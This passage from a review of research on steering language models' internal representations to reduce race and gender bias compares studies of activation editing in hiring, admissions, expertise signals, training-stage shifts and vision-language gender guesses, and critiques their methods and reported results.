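This is called **affine editing**. Suppose *u* is (1, 0) and the group averages are at 5 and 3 along it, so the midpoint is 4. Affine editing changes an activation of (5.5, 2) to (4, 2), while the subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues used on word embeddings would change it to (0, 2). Both methods erase every difference along *u*, but 4 is a typical value for the model and 0 may not be. In early trials, setting the value to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

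The table shows the gaps with Meta's details in the prompt, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour Black or female candidates, and negative ones favour White or male candidates.

| Model | Race gap, before → after (points) | Gender gap, before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 0.3 → −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 |
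| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 6.8 → 2.4 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the correction always brought the gap below 2.5%. This is true of the averages, in which gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. After the correction, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another.

The correction also worked when colleges, rather than names, hinted at a candidate's race. The researchers added membership of an alumni network to anonymised résumés, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory. Mistral favoured candidates from the first pair by an average of 7.6 points. After the correction, it favoured those from the second pair by about one point. The same direction therefore seems to respond to both names and colleges, as a general marker of race should.

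But the correction can raise interview rates for both groups as well as close the gap between them. Under one instruction, Gemma-3 12B chose to interview 43% of White candidates and 56% of Black candidates before the correction, and 72% and 73% after it. If the edit had removed only the influence of race, both rates would probably have ended up between 43% and 56%. The direction may also carry information about how selective the model should be, or the edit may disturb this model in some other way. Gemma-3 12B also lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while Mistral and Gemma-2 lost less than half a point. Karvonen and Marks don't report the effect of editing a random direction instead.

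The study barely tests transfer between occupations. The directions came from varied scenarios, but every résumé and vacancy was in information technology. A researcher could test transfer by applying the same directions to résumés from nurses, carpenters and cashiers and reporting the gap for each occupation.

### Do hiring preferences differ between jobs?

Studies of models' decisions give some reason to expect that one correction would work across jobs. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that models favoured women in a Japanese hiring context, by similar amounts for four different roles. The effect was 0.17 for nurses, 0.21 for finance managers, 0.22 for doctors and 0.26 for secretaries, measured in standard deviations of the difference between paired candidates. Women's share of the occupation made little difference.

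*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports a similar result for ethnicity. It tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that contained cultural clues, such as a candidate's languages and clubs. Candidates with Chinese-associated clues had the highest win rates, followed by Caucasian candidates, then Malay and Indian candidates at roughly the same level. This order was the same for male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral jobs. The largest difference in win rates was only 6.9 percentage points, for neutral jobs.

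A single correction can more easily fix a preference that hardly changes from job to job than one that changes direction. But the ethnicity study averaged over many models and groups of jobs, which could hide exceptions, and the Japanese study covered only four roles. Neither result shows whether the models use the same internal signal for each job.

### A race signal that depends on the prompt

Nguyen and Tan corrected decisions by averaging the contents of a race subspace, but their correction transferred much less successfully. The table shows their bias score, which is zero when race does not affect the decisions.

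| Model and decision | Task used to find the subspace | Bias score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, admissions | Admissions | 13.5 → 5.8 |
| Gemma 2B, hiring | Hiring | 8.6 → 5.3 |
| Gemma 2B, hiring | Admissions | 7.3 → 2.7 |
| Gemma 2B, admissions | Hiring | 11.9 → 8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, admissions | Admissions | 14.2 → 9.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hiring | Hiring | 26.8 → 37.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hiring | Admissions | 27.7 → 0 |

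In Gemma, correcting with a subspace found on the same task removed 57% of the bias in admissions and 38% in hiring. The admissions subspace reduced hiring bias more than the hiring subspace did, but a random subspace also achieved much of that reduction.

The perfect score in the last row is misleading because Llama hired every applicant. In the row above it, the correction reversed the bias. Llama's hiring rate fell from 83% to 20% for Asian applicants and rose from 50% to 85% for White applicants.

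The subspace that Nguyen and Tan found with ordinary sentences failed on bulleted lists, where correcting with it made Gemma reject nearly every applicant. A subspace found with bulleted lists transferred better, reducing the bias in ordinary sentences from 10.9 to 6.4, but replacing the whole activation with an average reduced it almost as much, to 7.3. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the subspace from ordinary sentences reduced the bias from 22.3 to 4.8, and averaging the whole activation reduced it to 5.1.

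Nguyen and Tan also tested each of the 40 job roles by swapping the contents of the subspace between two applicants and checking whether the decision changed as it would have if they had swapped the names. The same subspace worked better than the alternatives for a wide range of roles. A random swap did better for some roles, such as human resources specialists, where the model had little bias. If changing the name doesn't change the decision, a swap that does nothing gets a perfect score, so these exceptions don't show that Gemma uses a separate race signal for each role. However, the researchers used all the roles to find the subspace, so the test doesn't show that the subspace works for new roles.

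Several differences between the studies could explain why Karvonen and Marks had better results. Their models were larger, with 12 to 27 billion parameters, and they compared only two racial groups. They edited every layer and every token along one direction for race and one for gender. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token, but their subspace for Gemma took up 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, enough to encode much besides race. They also searched for the dimensions that best predicted decisions for one style of prompt, so the subspace could have included details of the prompt's layout. Averaging over many different scenarios should cancel out more of those details.

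### An "expertise" direction

A model might also treat groups differently because it links them with different levels of competence. Fuentes and Mueller studied this with the expertise direction described in the first section, which they built from sentences that don't mention any profession. They had GPT-5 write 100 work-related questions for each of 20 occupations and added a line about the user, such as one saying that the user is a woman and a developer. The expertise score is the position of the last token's activation along this direction.

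The score was higher in nearly every occupation when the user's stated profession matched the question. Moving the activations along the direction changed the reading level of the answers, though the size of the change varied by occupation. In a version of the résumé test from Karvonen and Marks, the same direction also changed hiring decisions about IT candidates. Gemma-2-2B normally accepted 50% of candidates, compared with 75% when the researchers moved its activations towards expertise and 25% when they moved them away.

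A user's group seems to affect this signal much less uniformly. When the prompt gave only the user's group, Gemma-2-2B had higher expertise scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B had high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Adding a relevant occupation usually reduced the differences between groups in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but often increased them in Gemma-2-9B.

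In the occupation-level appendix, differences by gender and income vary widely between professions and models. An average over the 20 occupations could therefore be close to zero even if the score favoured men in some and women in others. Adults, however, scored higher than children in every profession. The reading level of the answers showed no significant gender gap, but high-income users received more complex answers in most professions.

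Fuentes and Mueller make conflicting statements about the variation by gender and race, so it is unclear how much of it is real. In the introduction, they say that changing only the user's demographics significantly changes the expertise score, and in the main text they describe significant differences within particular occupations. But in the caption to the main results, they report no significant differences for gender or race, and in the appendix they report none in the hiring test, either in hiring rates or in expertise scores. With three models, 20 occupations and several pairs of groups, some differences will look large by chance, and they don't mention correcting for this.

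If the variation is real, it fits the mixed case from the first section. The models would use one expertise signal for all jobs, but a user's gender would change it by a different amount in each job. A developer who added a fixed amount to every woman's score would correct the bias in some professions and introduce one in others. Setting everyone's score to the same midpoint would remove the bias, but the model would also lose the difference between an expert and a beginner.

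### A shift during training

A model's bias can also change across many occupations at once during training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 through four stages. The first was the base model, which had learned only to continue text. The developers then trained it on example answers, next on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks that a computer can check.

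At each stage, Gadhia and colleagues asked the model for stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender in the prompts. Another model classified the main character in each of the 9,600 stories as male, female or unclear. After the three later stages, the odds of a female character were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those in the base model, respectively.

This looks like a shift common to all occupations, but the analysis assumed that it was. It used a formula of this kind:

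log-odds of a female character = stage + occupation + education + temperature

The temperature setting controls how varied the model's writing is. The formula has a single value for each stage, and that value applies equally to carpenters and secretaries. To test whether the shift differed between jobs, the researchers would have to add a separate value for each combination of stage and occupation.

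Percentages alone aren't enough to answer the question either. If the odds of a female character rose by a factor of 3.14 for every job, an occupation with 50% female characters would go to 76%, while one with 2% would only go to 6%. The second would seem almost unaffected even though its odds rose by the same factor. Gadhia and colleagues found that the model wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce for all but the most male-dominated occupations, and that this gap widened at each stage. A common shift would produce that pattern, but so could shifts that differ between occupations.

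Part of the shift may come from differences in the prompts. The base model received a first-person description and the opening words of a story, while the later versions received an instruction to write one. The odds changed most between the base model and the first of the later versions, which is also where the wording changed. The later increase from 2.31 to 3.14 is a fairer comparison because both versions received an instruction, but the margins of error overlap.

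Differences between occupations were far larger than the shift. Across all stages combined, the odds of a female character were more than 1,000 times higher for secretaries than for carpenters. If a developer undid a common shift, the model would write about fewer women in every job, but the gap between secretaries and carpenters would remain.

The first set of training examples doesn't explain the shift. It contained 7.7% more female words than male ones, a difference Gadhia and colleagues consider too small to account for the shift, and most of the occupations appeared mainly with men. If the model had copied each occupation's gender from these examples, its stories should have moved towards men for most jobs. The shift probably came from something less tied to particular occupations, but the study didn't look inside the model to find out what.

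### Guessing a worker's gender from a picture

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, did examine the internal workings of models. They tested four models that take both images and text, using 60 generated pictures for each of 15 occupations, with the workers' faces hidden or blurred. When prompted to guess "male" or "female", the models output "male" for 88–97% of the hairdressers and 72–97% of the babysitters, although more than 90% of US workers in both jobs are women.

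To measure what the models represented internally, the researchers compared activations for parts of each picture with the models' representations of words such as "mother" and "father". The occupations fell into three groups:

- **Male internally and in the answer:** for example, firefighter and construction worker.
- **Female internally and in the answer:** nurse and makeup artist.
- **Female internally but male in the answer:** for example, florist, hairdresser and preschool teacher.

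In the last group, the female signal was strongest in the middle layers and collapsed before the output. The signal also weakened for nurses and makeup artists but remained clearly female. The male signal for firefighters stayed strong throughout. No occupation had a male signal internally but a female answer, so the late layers pushed towards "male" across jobs. This changed the answer only for some of them.

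The researchers also removed a gender direction from one middle layer of Qwen2-VL-7B, using the difference between the model's representations of female and male words. They tested seven occupations with 20 pictures each and give figures for five:

| Occupation | "Female" answers, before → after | Distance from an even split, before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% → 30% | 15 → 20 |
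| Preschool teacher | 60% → 40% | 10 → 10 |
| Librarian | 50% → 40% | 0 → 10 |
| Pilot | 45% → 30% | 5 → 20 |
| Firefighter | 0% → 0% | 50 → 50 |

One direction influenced the answers for at least four occupations, including a mostly male one, which supports a shared gender signal. The uneven effects are only weak evidence against it. Each picture accounts for five percentage points, so the change for librarians comes from only two answers. The firefighter figure couldn't fall below zero, so it doesn't show whether the signal was present.

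The removal failed as a correction, though, because it brought none of the five occupations closer to an even split and moved three further away. Marin-Llobet and colleagues intended it to test cause and effect, not to debias the model, but the result shows a risk for developers. When a model defaults to male, removing a signal that mostly pushes towards "female" makes its answers more male, even if the signal is the same for every job.

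They also tried the opposite intervention, adding a female direction for occupations where the model answered "male" despite a female internal signal. This changed the answer to "female", while adding a random direction of the same size did not. The removal test did not include a random-direction control.

A correction that works for pictures might not work for text. When the researchers gave Qwen2-VL only the names of occupations, the female signal for nurses, florists and librarians grew stronger in the late layers instead of collapsing. Strengthening that signal to fix the model's answers about pictures could therefore worsen its stereotypes about the same jobs in text.
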